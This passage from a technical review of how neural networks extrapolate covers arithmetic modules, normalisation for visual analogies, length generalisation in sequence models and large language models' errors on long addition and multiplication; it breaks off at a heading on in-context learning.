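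### The gate between adding and multiplying

The gate that selects between adding and multiplying often selects the wrong operation, even when the data clearly show which is right. Madsen and Johansen put a gate between their addition and multiplication units and trained 100 networks on each operation. On multiplication 62 percent of the networks succeeded, and on addition 37 percent did. A gate that selected multiplication about 63 percent of the time, whatever the task, would produce roughly the same figures. With the original NALU paths and separate weights for each, the success rates were 22 percent for multiplication and 51 percent for addition.

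A lack of examples can't explain this, since training drew a fresh batch of 128 at every step, for up to five million steps. According to Madsen and Johansen, both paths converge early in training, and then the gate settles on one of them almost at random. The other path receives no useful correction after that. They abandoned the gate and stacked the units, so the person who builds the network has to choose the operation.

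The NALU's gate also has a problem with negative numbers. Because the gate depends on the inputs, reversing their signs reverses its setting. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) gives the example of a gate that is at 0.99 for (2, 2) and therefore at 0.01 for (−2, −2), so the unit adds in one case and multiplies in the other. A later version, iNALU, makes the gate independent of the inputs, gives each path its own weights, restores lost signs and restarts training when it gets stuck.

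In *The Domain Mixed Unit* (Curry, 2025), training reliably set a gate to the correct operation, but on an easier problem. One version of the unit handled addition and multiplication, and another handled subtraction and division. Both succeeded in every run, with 25 random seeds for each of the four operations and nine input ranges. Each unit received only the two relevant numbers, and Curry fixed their weights in advance at 1 and 1 or at 1 and −1, so training had to set only the gate. When training also adjusted those weights, the unit succeeded much less often.

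### Division

The multiplication unit cannot divide. *Neural Power Units* (Heim, Pevný and Šmídl, 2020) returns to logarithms but uses complex numbers to keep track of signs, and adds a gate that turns irrelevant inputs into 1. In a benchmark by Mistry and colleagues that gave each module just two numbers, none of the modules available by then learned division in all nine input ranges. The iNALU succeeded fully in three ranges, the most of any module.

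In *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021) gave their unit both each input and its reciprocal. Dividing by x then becomes multiplying by 1/x, which requires only weights between 0 and 1. When two of the ten inputs were relevant, this unit succeeded in 91.6 percent of runs, averaged over the nine ranges, compared with 85.3 percent for an improved version of the power unit.

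These averages depend heavily on which input ranges the benchmark includes. When the ten inputs came from −100 to 100, or from −50 to 50, every module failed in every run. Across three bell-shaped distributions, the reciprocal unit's success rate varied from 4 to 92 percent.

### Polynomial networks

Polynomial networks multiply features, meaning the outputs of ordinary units, instead of trying to select individual inputs. In the version that Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, analyse, every layer computes ReLU features of the original input and multiplies them by the previous layer's output, position by position:

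y₁ = ReLU(W₁x), yₙ = ReLU(Wₙx) ∗ yₙ₋₁

Ignoring constant factors, a network with N such layers has degree N. If one unit outputs x₁ and the matching unit in the next layer outputs x₂, their product is x₁x₂.

Wu and colleagues proved that a very wide network of this kind extrapolates as a polynomial of degree N or less along any direction from the origin. They also proved that ordinary ReLU networks of any depth extrapolate in a straight line, extending the two-layer theorem of Xu's team. A polynomial network can therefore grow as fast as a product of two inputs, while an ordinary network grows too slowly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the polynomial network learns the right polynomial.

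A further theorem is meant to give such a guarantee for degree 2. It states that the network extrapolates any quadratic function exactly if the training set contains a full set of perpendicular directions and their opposites. The same condition is enough for linear functions.

As stated, this can't be true for a product of two different inputs. The required points are then (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The product x₁x₂ is zero at all four, so a training set with only these points can't distinguish it from the function that returns zero everywhere, whatever the architecture. The training set would need another point, such as (1, 1).

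Wu's team tested the idea on x₁² + x₂², which has no x₁x₂ term. The polynomial network extrapolated well when the training points covered all directions, and failed when both inputs were always positive. In another experiment, networks learned to do arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits, training on 90 of the 100 possible pairs. On the other ten, multiplying features raised the accuracy of convolutional networks from 61.7 to 82.5 percent. All the digits were from 0 to 9, so the experiment tested new combinations, not larger numbers.

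### Where these modules stand in 2026

Changing the architecture helps with some functions more than others. In *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), a modified network cut the squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave, but only from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic. On a tanh curve, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076.

Researchers have also begun to put arithmetic layers inside language models. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) reports that a model with such layers did better than the base model on word problems with numbers of 14 to 20 digits, longer than any in training. To check that the model used these layers, the researchers replaced the stored numbers with others from the same problem. Accuracy on additions of that length then fell to 2.3 percent.

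Other recent work treats arithmetic as a procedure on digits instead of an operation on whole quantities. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes small networks that train on numbers of three or five digits and then add and multiply far longer ones. The procedures extracted from these networks are simple enough to prove correct. *Sketchpad* (2026) extends exact arithmetic to division and square roots with a pretrained image-and-text model, and certifies the trained weights by checking every case. Specialised arithmetic units are now one approach among several, and digit-based methods have made more progress on long numbers.

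### The pair (1, 2) again

In all these experiments, the training data identify the operation. The pair (1, 2) doesn't, and built-in arithmetic leaves the choice open, as a small calculation shows. Take two NALUs that feed a third, and suppose that training has brought every weight to exactly 0 or 1 and every gate fully to one side. For a positive input x, each of the first two units can output x. It can also output 1, because the logarithm path with a weight of 0 gives exp(0). If the third unit adds, three of the possible networks are:

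| Outputs of the first two units | Their sum | Answer to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x and 1 | x + 1 | 4 |
| x and x | 2x | 6 |

All three rules fit (1, 2) exactly and use whole-number weights, so a penalty on non-integer weights can't distinguish among them. Only 2x also fits a second pair, (2, 4).

With the pair (3, 6) instead, the same network would have to double its input, because it has no way to produce the 3 in x + 3. This doesn't show a preference for ratios, because the network would not triple its input if given the pair (3, 9). It can compute neither x + 6 nor 3x, but the third unit can multiply x by x, so the network would square its input and answer 16 for the input 4, where tripling gives 12.

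## Visual analogies with larger objects

Arithmetic modules build an operation into a network. Another approach is to remove absolute size from the numbers that reach a network's later layers, so that those layers receive the same input for large and small objects. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach on analogies between pictures. The networks learned to complete analogies about small squares and then had to apply the same relation to larger ones.

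### The Visual Analogy Extrapolation Challenge

Webb and colleagues built the Visual Analogy Extrapolation Challenge, a benchmark of problems of the form A:B::C:D ("A is to B as C is to D"). Each term is a 128-by-128-pixel picture of a green square on a grey background. The squares vary in size, brightness, horizontal position and vertical position, and each property has 42 evenly spaced levels. The square's width increases by 2 pixels per size level, from 3 pixels at level 1 to 85 pixels at level 42.

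Only one property changes within a problem, and the step from A to B equals the step from C to D. For example, if A, B and C have size levels 1, 2 and 3, D has size level 4. The network has to pick D from seven pictures, and the six wrong ones differ from D only in the property that changes. Random guessing gets 14.3 percent right.

Training used levels 1 to 7 of every property, which the researchers call Region 1. They drew 19,040 problems from it, about a tenth of all the valid ones, and the same number for each test region or scale. There were two kinds of test:

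- In the translation test, all four properties moved up together, to levels 8 to 14 in Region 2 and so on up to levels 36 to 42 in Region 6.
- In the scale test, the researchers multiplied levels 1 to 7 by a number from 2 to 6. At scale 3, the levels 1, 2, 3, 4 become 3, 6, 9, 12.

Multiplying the levels does not multiply the squares' widths by the same factor. Tripling levels 1 and 2 to 3 and 6 changes the widths from 3 and 5 pixels to 7 and 13. Only the difference between the widths triples, from 2 to 6 pixels. Some levels also stay inside the training range, such as 2, 4 and 6 at scale 2.

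The network's convolutional encoder turns each picture into 256 numbers. An LSTM then reads the numbers for A, B, C and one candidate answer and scores that candidate. After the LSTM has scored all seven candidates, training raises the probability of the correct one. The researchers trained eight networks for each method. Most networks trained for 10,000 steps of 32 problems, or about 17 passes through the training set.

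### Temporal context normalisation

Webb and colleagues' method, temporal context normalisation, acts between the encoder and the LSTM. For each of the 256 numbers, it takes the values z₁ to z₄ for the four terms and rescales them:

μ = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄)/4

σ = √(Σⱼ (zⱼ − μ)²/4 + ε)

new zⱼ = γ(zⱼ − μ)/σ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β, which start at 1 and 0 and are the same for every problem. With those starting values and a negligible ε, the method has this effect on a few sets of four numbers:

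| Values | Mean | Spread | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.12 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 3, 6, 9, 12 | 7.5 | 3.35 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12.5 | 1.12 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 1.87 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |

Subtracting the mean removes any amount added to all four values, and dividing by the spread removes any factor that multiplies them. The first three rows therefore become identical. The last row, which has a wrong answer to 1:2::3:?, stays different.

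Of the more common methods, batch normalisation takes the mean and spread across different problems, and layer normalisation takes them across the numbers that describe a single item. Layer normalisation made the networks of Ziomek and colleagues level off outside their training range.

### Accuracy by distance from the training range

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers in the translation test. Batch normalisation appears twice because Webb and colleagues tested it both with the mean and spread of the training data, as is usual, and with values recalculated from batches of test problems.

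| Method | Region 1 (training) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal context | 99.1 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 61.6 |
| Layer, inside the LSTM | 100.0 | 52.1 | 44.5 | 35.7 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| Layer, on the encoder's output | 99.0 | 25.2 | 22.9 | 22.4 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Batch, recalculated | 99.5 | 29.0 | 26.8 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| Batch, from training data | 99.9 | 33.5 | 19.1 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
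| None | 94.8 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 19.1 | 17.8 | 16.7 |

The scale test gave a similar ranking:

| Method | Scale 1 (training) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal context | 98.8 | 77.8 | 61.2 | 54.4 | 51.2 | 48.7 |
| Layer, inside the LSTM | 100.0 | 44.1 | 28.1 | 23.4 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Batch, recalculated | 99.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 21.2 |
| Batch, from training data | 99.9 | 40.2 | 25.7 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 19.9 |
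| None | 94.4 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Without normalisation, the networks learned the training problems but performed close to chance on the others. They trained for 500,000 steps, 50 times as many as the networks with temporal context normalisation, so too few steps can't explain the failure. The training problems were repeated throughout and all came from the same seven levels, and the experiment did not vary the number or range of training examples.

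Temporal context normalisation helped a great deal, but accuracy still fell by about 20 points as soon as the squares were larger than those in training. Normalisation acts on the encoder's output rather than the sizes. If that output were an exact linear function of the level, the LSTM would receive the same input in every region and accuracy would not fall. But the encoder had trained only on small squares, and normalisation can't make a nonlinear response to larger ones linear.

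The results for separate properties fit this explanation. In Region 6, the networks with temporal context normalisation solved 87 percent of the brightness problems, 77 percent of the size problems, 57 percent of the vertical position problems and 37 percent of the horizontal position problems. Brightness is already a number in each pixel, whereas the encoder has to work out size and position from many pixels. Webb and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers also discard some information about position.

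### Equal differences in training and testing

The experiment measures whether a relation that a network has already learned still holds after a shift or a change of scale. It doesn't show whether networks prefer differences or ratios, because every analogy in the benchmark keeps the difference and the networks are trained to do the same. For 1:2::3:?, keeping the difference gives level 4, while keeping the ratio of the level numbers would give level 6. The pair (1, 2) alone doesn't rule out 6, but training would correct a network that chose it.

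The method would even remove the information a network needs to recognise equal ratios if it were applied directly to sizes. In the sizes 1, 2, 3, 6, the ratio of 1 to 2 equals the ratio of 3 to 6, while the corresponding ratios in 11, 12, 13, 16 differ, yet both sets become −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60. A ratio depends on how far each number is from zero, and subtracting the mean discards that. An encoder that produced logarithms could avoid the problem, since equal ratios are equal differences between logarithms. Webb and colleagues' training did not favour logarithms, and the encoder's main direction of variation closely followed a linear function of the levels.

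### Which items to normalise together

The method works only if the mean and spread come from pictures in the same problem. In one control, Webb and colleagues calculated them over groups of five consecutive pictures, so each group mixed two problems. Accuracy fell to 55 percent on the training region and to between 32 and 42 percent on the other regions. Calculating them over four pictures from different problems in a batch raised accuracy outside the training region to between 46 and 56 percent, still well below the full method.

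A second dataset, from *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019), required a different grouping. Each puzzle has two rows of three pictures. The top row shows a progression, for example in brightness, and the network chooses one of four pictures to complete the same progression in the bottom row, which may use a different attribute, such as size. In the extrapolation test, the bottom row has values outside the training range.

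Hill and colleagues' own network scored 62 percent on this test, compared with 93 percent for new values inside the range. It was trained on problems in which every wrong answer completed some other progression. With ordinary wrong answers in training, the same kind of network scored 43 percent.

Webb and colleagues raised the score to 67.6 percent by normalising all six pictures together, and to 74.2 percent by normalising each row separately. Batch normalisation gave 66.1 percent. Suppose the top row has sizes 1, 2, 3 and the bottom row 11, 12, 13. Normalising all six together gives −1.18, −0.99, −0.79 and 0.79, 0.99, 1.18, so the gap between the rows is much larger than the steps within them. Both rows become −1.22, 0, 1.22 when each is normalised separately.

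Normalising each pair separately would ruin the four-term analogies, however, because any two different numbers would become −1 and 1, and every candidate larger than C would look the same. The network's designer therefore has to know which comparisons matter. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (2020) similarly reports that the normalisation method helped every model on every task, but that one task, matching pairs of pictures, worked better with each pair normalised separately.

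Later networks have made little progress on Hill and colleagues' extrapolation test. In *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) built temporal context normalisation into a new network. It scored 68 percent, and the best result in their comparison was 74 percent. On a larger set of puzzles, each with eight possible answers, their network scored 98.1 percent on familiar values but only 19.9 percent on the extrapolation test, even after training on 1.2 million puzzles.

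### Restoring the absolute size

Some tasks need the information that normalisation removes. Webb and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next picture in a sequence of 20, in which a white square smoothly changed its size and position. The squares were 3 to 13 pixels wide in training and 13 to 31 in the test. Normalised numbers can show that a square is growing steadily, but they can't show how large to draw it. The researchers therefore kept the mean and spread and reversed the calculation before drawing the prediction:

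restored z = σ · (predicted z) + μ

| Method | Mean squared error per pixel |
|---|---|
| Temporal context | 0.0056 |
| Batch, recalculated | 0.0095 |
| Batch, from training data | 0.0507 |
| None | 0.0675 |

A black picture would have an error of about 0.12, and the networks without normalisation did only moderately better. The best result is equivalent to getting about 23 of the 4,096 pixels completely wrong. Webb and colleagues say that no part of the system had seen objects outside the training range in the two analogy datasets. This implies that the encoder had seen larger squares in this test, which made it easier in that respect.

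### Invariance to scale as a design choice

A network that only has to name an object can permanently discard the object's absolute size. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, do this with several copies of a network that share their weights but blur the picture by different amounts. Enlarging a picture by a factor s divides the slopes of its edges by s. Each copy multiplies the slopes it measures by its blur width, so a copy with s times the blur responds to the enlarged picture as the original copy did to the original picture. Taking the maximum or average over the copies gives nearly the same answer at any size they cover.

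These networks classified objects fairly well at sizes from half to twice the training size. An earlier design, in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (2021), kept its accuracy over an eightfold range after training at a single size, if the pictures had enough resolution and the objects didn't reach the edges. The same study found that one older network with several scale channels did no better than an ordinary convolutional network, so processing a picture at several scales isn't enough by itself.

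Raising the resolution is different from testing on larger objects, because each object covers more pixels but fills the same share of the picture. In *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026), an image classifier trained on pictures 224 pixels wide kept its accuracy on pictures up to 640 pixels wide.

*Determinantal Point Process Attention Over Grid Cell Code* (Mondal, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) again tested equal-difference analogies, using points in a plane instead of pictures. The researchers described each point with 900 units modelled on grid cells, brain cells that respond at regularly repeating locations. An extra training step selected the repeat distance at which the units varied most and duplicated one another least. The networks' accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the researchers shifted the points or multiplied their coordinates by up to 9, and was far higher than that of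 networks using temporal context normalisation with the same code. But the code covered the whole test area from the start, so no encoder had to extrapolate.

In a separate task, the networks received a label for addition or multiplication and chose the answer from seven options. When results fell beyond the training range, an LSTM was nearly perfect at adding but only 65 percent correct at multiplying. Mondal and colleagues found that the selected code did not fully preserve the structure of multiplication. Because the label specified the operation, the gap shows that the LSTM extrapolated multiplication less well, not that it preferred adding.

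### Drawing an object at a requested size

Networks that generate images still struggle to extrapolate scale. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to draw a circle with a given radius. These models produce a picture by gradually removing noise. The training radii were the whole numbers from 5 to 20 pixels. The models drew 96.8 percent of circles correctly at radii between those values, but only 51.5 percent outside the range. They were reliable up to 24 pixels and failed from 27 onwards. Like the copying tasks, this task can't show whether a network is adding or multiplying.

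Training on more pictures made no clear difference to accuracy. On a narrower set of new radii, accuracy was 77.6 percent with 10,000 training pictures and 80.4 percent with 80,000, a difference within the variation between runs. A model with about 14 times as many weights did no better on size. Changing the range of radii in training did change the range over which the model succeeded. A model trained on radii of 9 to 16 pixels succeeded from 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 succeeded from 7 to at least 32.

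Accuracy outside the range also depended on how the model received the radius. It was 51.5 percent when the radius was given as a plain number, below 10 percent with either of two standard wave-based codes, and zero when a pretrained text encoder processed a sentence stating the radius.

Sethi and colleagues also asked eight pretrained image generators for red circles with diameters from 10 to 90 percent of the picture's width. The slope of the drawn diameter against the requested one was between 0.013 and 0.076, whereas following the request would give a slope of 1. As the requested diameter increased from 10 to 90 percent, the drawn diameter tended to grow by at most about 6 percent of the picture's width, which is close to the constant rule.

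## How much data it takes to carry one rule to other lengths

Sethi and colleagues' circle-drawing models benefited from a wider range of training radii, but not clearly from more pictures. For sequences, the similar question is whether a network needs examples at every length, or whether a few lengths are enough for it to learn a rule that works at the others. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured this in more than 200,000 training runs.

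In the tasks below, the training data or the wording of the question identifies the operation. The results therefore show how accurately a network computes on longer inputs, not whether it would add or double after seeing the pair (1, 2).

### Finding the smallest sufficient training set

The main task is modular addition. The network receives a sequence of whole numbers from 0 to m − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by m. With m = 5, the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 adds up to 10, so the answer is 0. In a second task, the network combines reorderings of five items, and the result depends on the order in which they are applied.

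Ebrahimi and colleagues trained each network to produce one of three kinds of output. Some gave only the final sum. Others read the whole sequence and then wrote every partial sum, which in the example are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The rest gave each partial sum as soon as they had read the corresponding number.

The researchers also chose the lengths of the training sequences in three ways:

- fixed, with every sequence at the maximum length L;
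- uniform, with lengths drawn at random from 2 to L;
- short-to-long, which uses up all the sequences of one length before including any of the next.

Up to 15 networks were trained on each dataset size, one for each combination of three learning rates and five random seeds. A size was sufficient if at least one network had a loss below 0.0001 on held-out sequences. The search started with the largest available dataset, which had 16 million examples, or all the sequences that existed if there were fewer. It repeatedly divided the size by 1,000 until training failed, then narrowed down the smallest sufficient size.

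The table gives the results for m = 5 and uniform lengths. The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one.

| Required output | Network | Lengths up to 5 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final sum only | Transformer | 2,600 | not learned | not learned |
| | LSTM | 387 | not learned | not learned |
| Partial sums after the whole input | Transformer | 148 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| | LSTM | 2,000 | 68,100 | 2.1 million |
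| Partial sums during the input | Transformer | 671 | 2 million | not learned |
| | LSTM | 153 | 80 | 47 |

Trained only on final sums, the transformer needed 2,600 examples to learn the task for lengths up to 5. That was most of the available data, since only 3,900 such sequences exist and the researchers held out a fifth of them. For lengths up to 10, it failed even with about 12 million examples, while the LSTM needed 707. The transformer never learned the task from final sums alone when m was 10 or more, and the LSTM failed when m was 20 or more. The dense state-space model, another recurrent network, multiplies its memory by a matrix that each input selects. It learned the m = 5 task for lengths up to 30 from 1,100 examples.

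The LSTM did best when it gave the partial sums during the input. In that format, it needed fewer examples as the sequences got longer, because each one contained more partial sums to learn from. The transformer did best when it wrote the partial sums after the input and could look back at them. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the LSTM has trouble with this second format because it must recall the whole input from a fixed-size memory.

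### Short sequences as training for long ones

The short-to-long results show most directly whether learning one length helps a network with another. The LSTM that gave partial sums as it read the input needed 148 examples to learn lengths up to 10, and 235 to learn lengths up to 30. With m = 5, there are 25 sequences of length 2, 125 of length 3 and 625 of length 4, so its training data contained no sequence longer than four numbers.

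The transformer that wrote partial sums afterwards needed 2.4 million examples for lengths up to 10. There are almost exactly that many sequences of lengths 2 to 9, so the model apparently succeeded only once the data included some sequences of length 10. With m = 2, the same transformer needed 824 examples, and about 820 of the available training sequences were shorter than 10.

For lengths up to 20 with m = 5, this transformer failed in the short-to-long condition. Training reached the limit of 16 million examples at length 11, so it included no longer sequences. With training lengths distributed uniformly, the transformer needed only 1,700 examples. Covering the range of lengths mattered far more than the number of examples, much as ReLU networks needed training inputs in every direction.

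Ebrahimi and colleagues summarise how much the lengths help one another in a sharing factor:

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here Nₙ is the number of examples a separate network needs to learn only length n, and N_joint is the number a single network needs to learn all the lengths together. A value above 1 means examples at one length help the network learn other lengths. A value near 1 means the network learns each length separately, and a value below 1 means the lengths interfere with one another.

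For the transformer that wrote partial sums afterwards, κ was 0.28, which can be roughly checked against the other results. The transformer needed about 30 examples when every sequence had the same length, whether that length was 5 or 10. At that rate, nine separate networks for lengths 2 to 10 would need roughly 270 examples in total, but a single network for all nine lengths needed 1,100. The same rough estimate gives a sharing factor of 6 or 7 for the LSTM that gave partial sums during the input.

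The researchers attribute the difference to what they call induction bias. A recurrent network has to update its memory at every step using the same weights. A transformer can recompute the answer from the whole input, so it can learn a different method for each length. Transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia, two families of language models, had similarly low sharing factors. The pattern was the same for reorderings.

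But recurrence alone wasn't enough. The researchers also trained networks on as much data as possible, then tested them on sequences twice as long as any in training. The transformers scored at or close to chance with every kind of output. The LSTMs that gave partial sums during the input scored perfectly for every m up to 15, but those that gave them afterwards mostly scored close to chance.

These figures describe the best of 15 small networks on artificial tasks, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other settings.

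### A sudden improvement at one length

More data can also have little effect for a while and then suddenly help. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a one-layer transformer on between 144 and 1,008 four-digit additions. They averaged over more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size and fitted a curve, which for one change of slope has the form

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

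where x is the number of examples and y is the measure of performance. If a is negligible, the curve on logarithmic axes is close to a straight line with slope −c₀ before x = d and −(c₀ + c₁) after it. A small f makes the change abrupt.

For four-digit addition, the improvement came at about 415 examples. The researchers could predict the rest of the curve only if they fitted it to results that included at least 720 examples. Even with simulated data free of random variation, they needed results from 415 examples, so smaller experiments would have shown little sign of the improvement. The experiment used only four-digit additions, so it doesn't show whether the transformer could add five-digit numbers.

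Multiplication can be much harder to learn, even at a single length. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that transformers with 2 to 12 layers all got less than 1 percent of four-digit multiplications right under standard training, however long they trained. According to *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training* (Çelebi, 2025), these networks failed to store and retrieve the intermediate results they needed.

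### Position codes and digit order

A transformer adding two long numbers has to match digits with the same place value. If it reads one digit at a time, matching digits are 11 symbols apart in a ten-digit addition and 31 apart in a thirty-digit one. A network trained on up to 20 digits has never had to connect symbols 31 apart in this way.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reviews several ways of dealing with this. Rotary codes, which most current language models use, become unreliable at distances not seen in training. ALiBi reduces attention to distant symbols, which helps with ordinary text but hurts addition. Abacus embeddings label each digit by its place within its own number, so digits in the same place get the same label at any length. Researchers have combined these embeddings with a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, making the model more like a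 recurrent network.

Writing the answer backwards also helps. In normal order, the network starts with the first digit of the sum, which can depend on the last digits of the inputs. For example, 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000. If the network writes the units first, it can work out each carry as it goes.

Training time can matter too. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that, for another architecture designed for exact arithmetic, longer training was associated with better performance on longer inputs in both addition and multiplication.

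Ni notes that methods like Abacus embeddings usually have to be used from the start of training, so they are difficult to add to an existing language model. Ordinary further training is easier, but what the model learns may not extend far beyond the lengths it was trained on. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) trained a small set of weights added to the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 25,600 additions with up to 12 digits. Accuracy was 91.5 percent for 1 to 12 digits, 13.0 percent for 13 to 20, and zero for 21 to 30. The author notes that other training methods extend better to longer numbers.

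In the same study, an AI agent wrote new weights into the model without training them on examples. All ten attempts, including five in a smaller model, produced perfect scores on test additions of up to 30 digits. The agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits, though it could request accuracy scores at longer lengths. The new weights carried out column addition, so a language model with such weights can represent a procedure that training on short additions had not produced. The new weights can still fail when several columns in a row add up to 9, which rarely happens with random numbers.

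### Long addition in large language models

Even after training on enormous collections of text, the large language models of 2025 still made mistakes in long additions. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. They told the models to add two random numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer, with 100 problems at each length. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better, and its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result.

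Two types of error accounted for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's:

- In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number relative to the other. For 555,555 + 123,456, it might start writing 5,679,006, which is the sum of 5,555,550 and 123,456, instead of 679,011.
- In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. Answering 39 to 10 + 19 is an example.

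Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors involved close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's involved misaligned numbers. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, with any left over in a shorter group. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

Bie and colleagues found that errors at close carries were largely independent of one another. If a model has probability p of making an error at each close carry, its probability of correctly solving an addition with n close carries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a 75-digit addition has about 15 close carries, so a 1 percent error rate at each would give a correct answer about 86 percent of the time. A model can therefore use the right procedure at every length and still become less accurate as the numbers get longer.

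Some models may also change procedure with length. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a formula to relate accuracy to length in additions by a Gemini Flash model, a Gemini Pro model and DeepSeek. The formula did not fit the Pro model's results until the prompt made the model write out the steps of a set procedure. The paper suggests that the Pro model had been using different methods at different lengths, but it did not observe those methods directly. Such a change of method would resemble the separate solutions in Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers.

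Accuracy depends on which digits are added as well as how many there are. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model on adding numbers of two to six digits, with some prompts allowing written steps. The models got at least 96.8 percent right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6 to 73.8 percent when the digits looked likely to produce a long chain of carries but didn't.

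### Multiplication errors and written steps

In *Close enough?* (2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The models had no tools and could use at most ten tokens (pieces of text) per answer, so they couldn't write out steps. Accuracy ranged from 25.0 percent for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8 percent for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Gemma-4-E2B got 40 percent of the two-digit by two-digit problems right, but only 0.8 percent of the three-digit by four-digit ones.

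When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit differed from the correct one by an even number 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent expected by chance. For example, it might write 6 instead of 4, but seldom 5. In the highest columns, most of its errors were off by one. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern in the tens column. Qwen3.5-2B's answers were wrong by only 1.1 percent on average, so it was usually close to the product and wasn't adding the two numbers.

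Written steps can help a great deal with longer inputs. Ni tested three newer model families on 44 combinations of number tasks and formats, including arithmetic and comparing and converting numbers. Ni ran Gemini 3 with its reasoning set to minimal or high.

| Model | Correct on shorter inputs (%) | Correct on longer inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
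| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4 | 85.0 |

High reasoning nearly removed the drop in accuracy on longer inputs, but used about 21 times as many tokens. It also made Gemini 3 slightly less accurate on shorter inputs.

Even when it writes out its steps, a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested reasoning models on arithmetic in base 10 and base 7. On six-digit multiplication in base 7, R1-14B got 14 percent of problems right on the first attempt, but solved 84 percent at least once in 32 attempts.

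None of these studies of large models varied the amount of training data, so they can't show how many more examples would have helped. They do show that training on a very large collection of text did not guarantee exact arithmetic on long numbers. Ni calls the longer inputs "out of domain", but the companies have not said which lengths their models trained on. Long numbers are rare in ordinary text, so even a very large collection may contain few additions of 50-digit numbers, just as the balance-scale networks saw few torque problems.

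Newer models have done better on multiplication. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, has seven problems, the hardest of which is to multiply two nine-digit numbers. No model solved the hardest problem in May 2025, but in an update of 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 of their answers right. In an earlier round, described in *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, models wrote out their working, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those for answers alone. As of early December 2026, GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 appear to have no published results on comparable tests of long addition or multiplication.

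## Language models given number pairs and ratio problems

A pretrained language model can receive the pair (1, 2) in its prompt instead of its training data. For example, the model can be given the text "1 → 2, 3 →" to continue while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context learning as the product of two nested kinds of learning. The slow kind happens during pretraining, when a model adjusts its weights on an enormous number of texts, in many of which the earlier parts help to predict the later ones. This produces the fast kind, in which the model uses the text in its prompt to predict what comes next. For example, a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci" leads the model to translate "goodbye", because its training texts contained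 many parallel lists that continued in the same way.

### How expectations can settle an ambiguous pair

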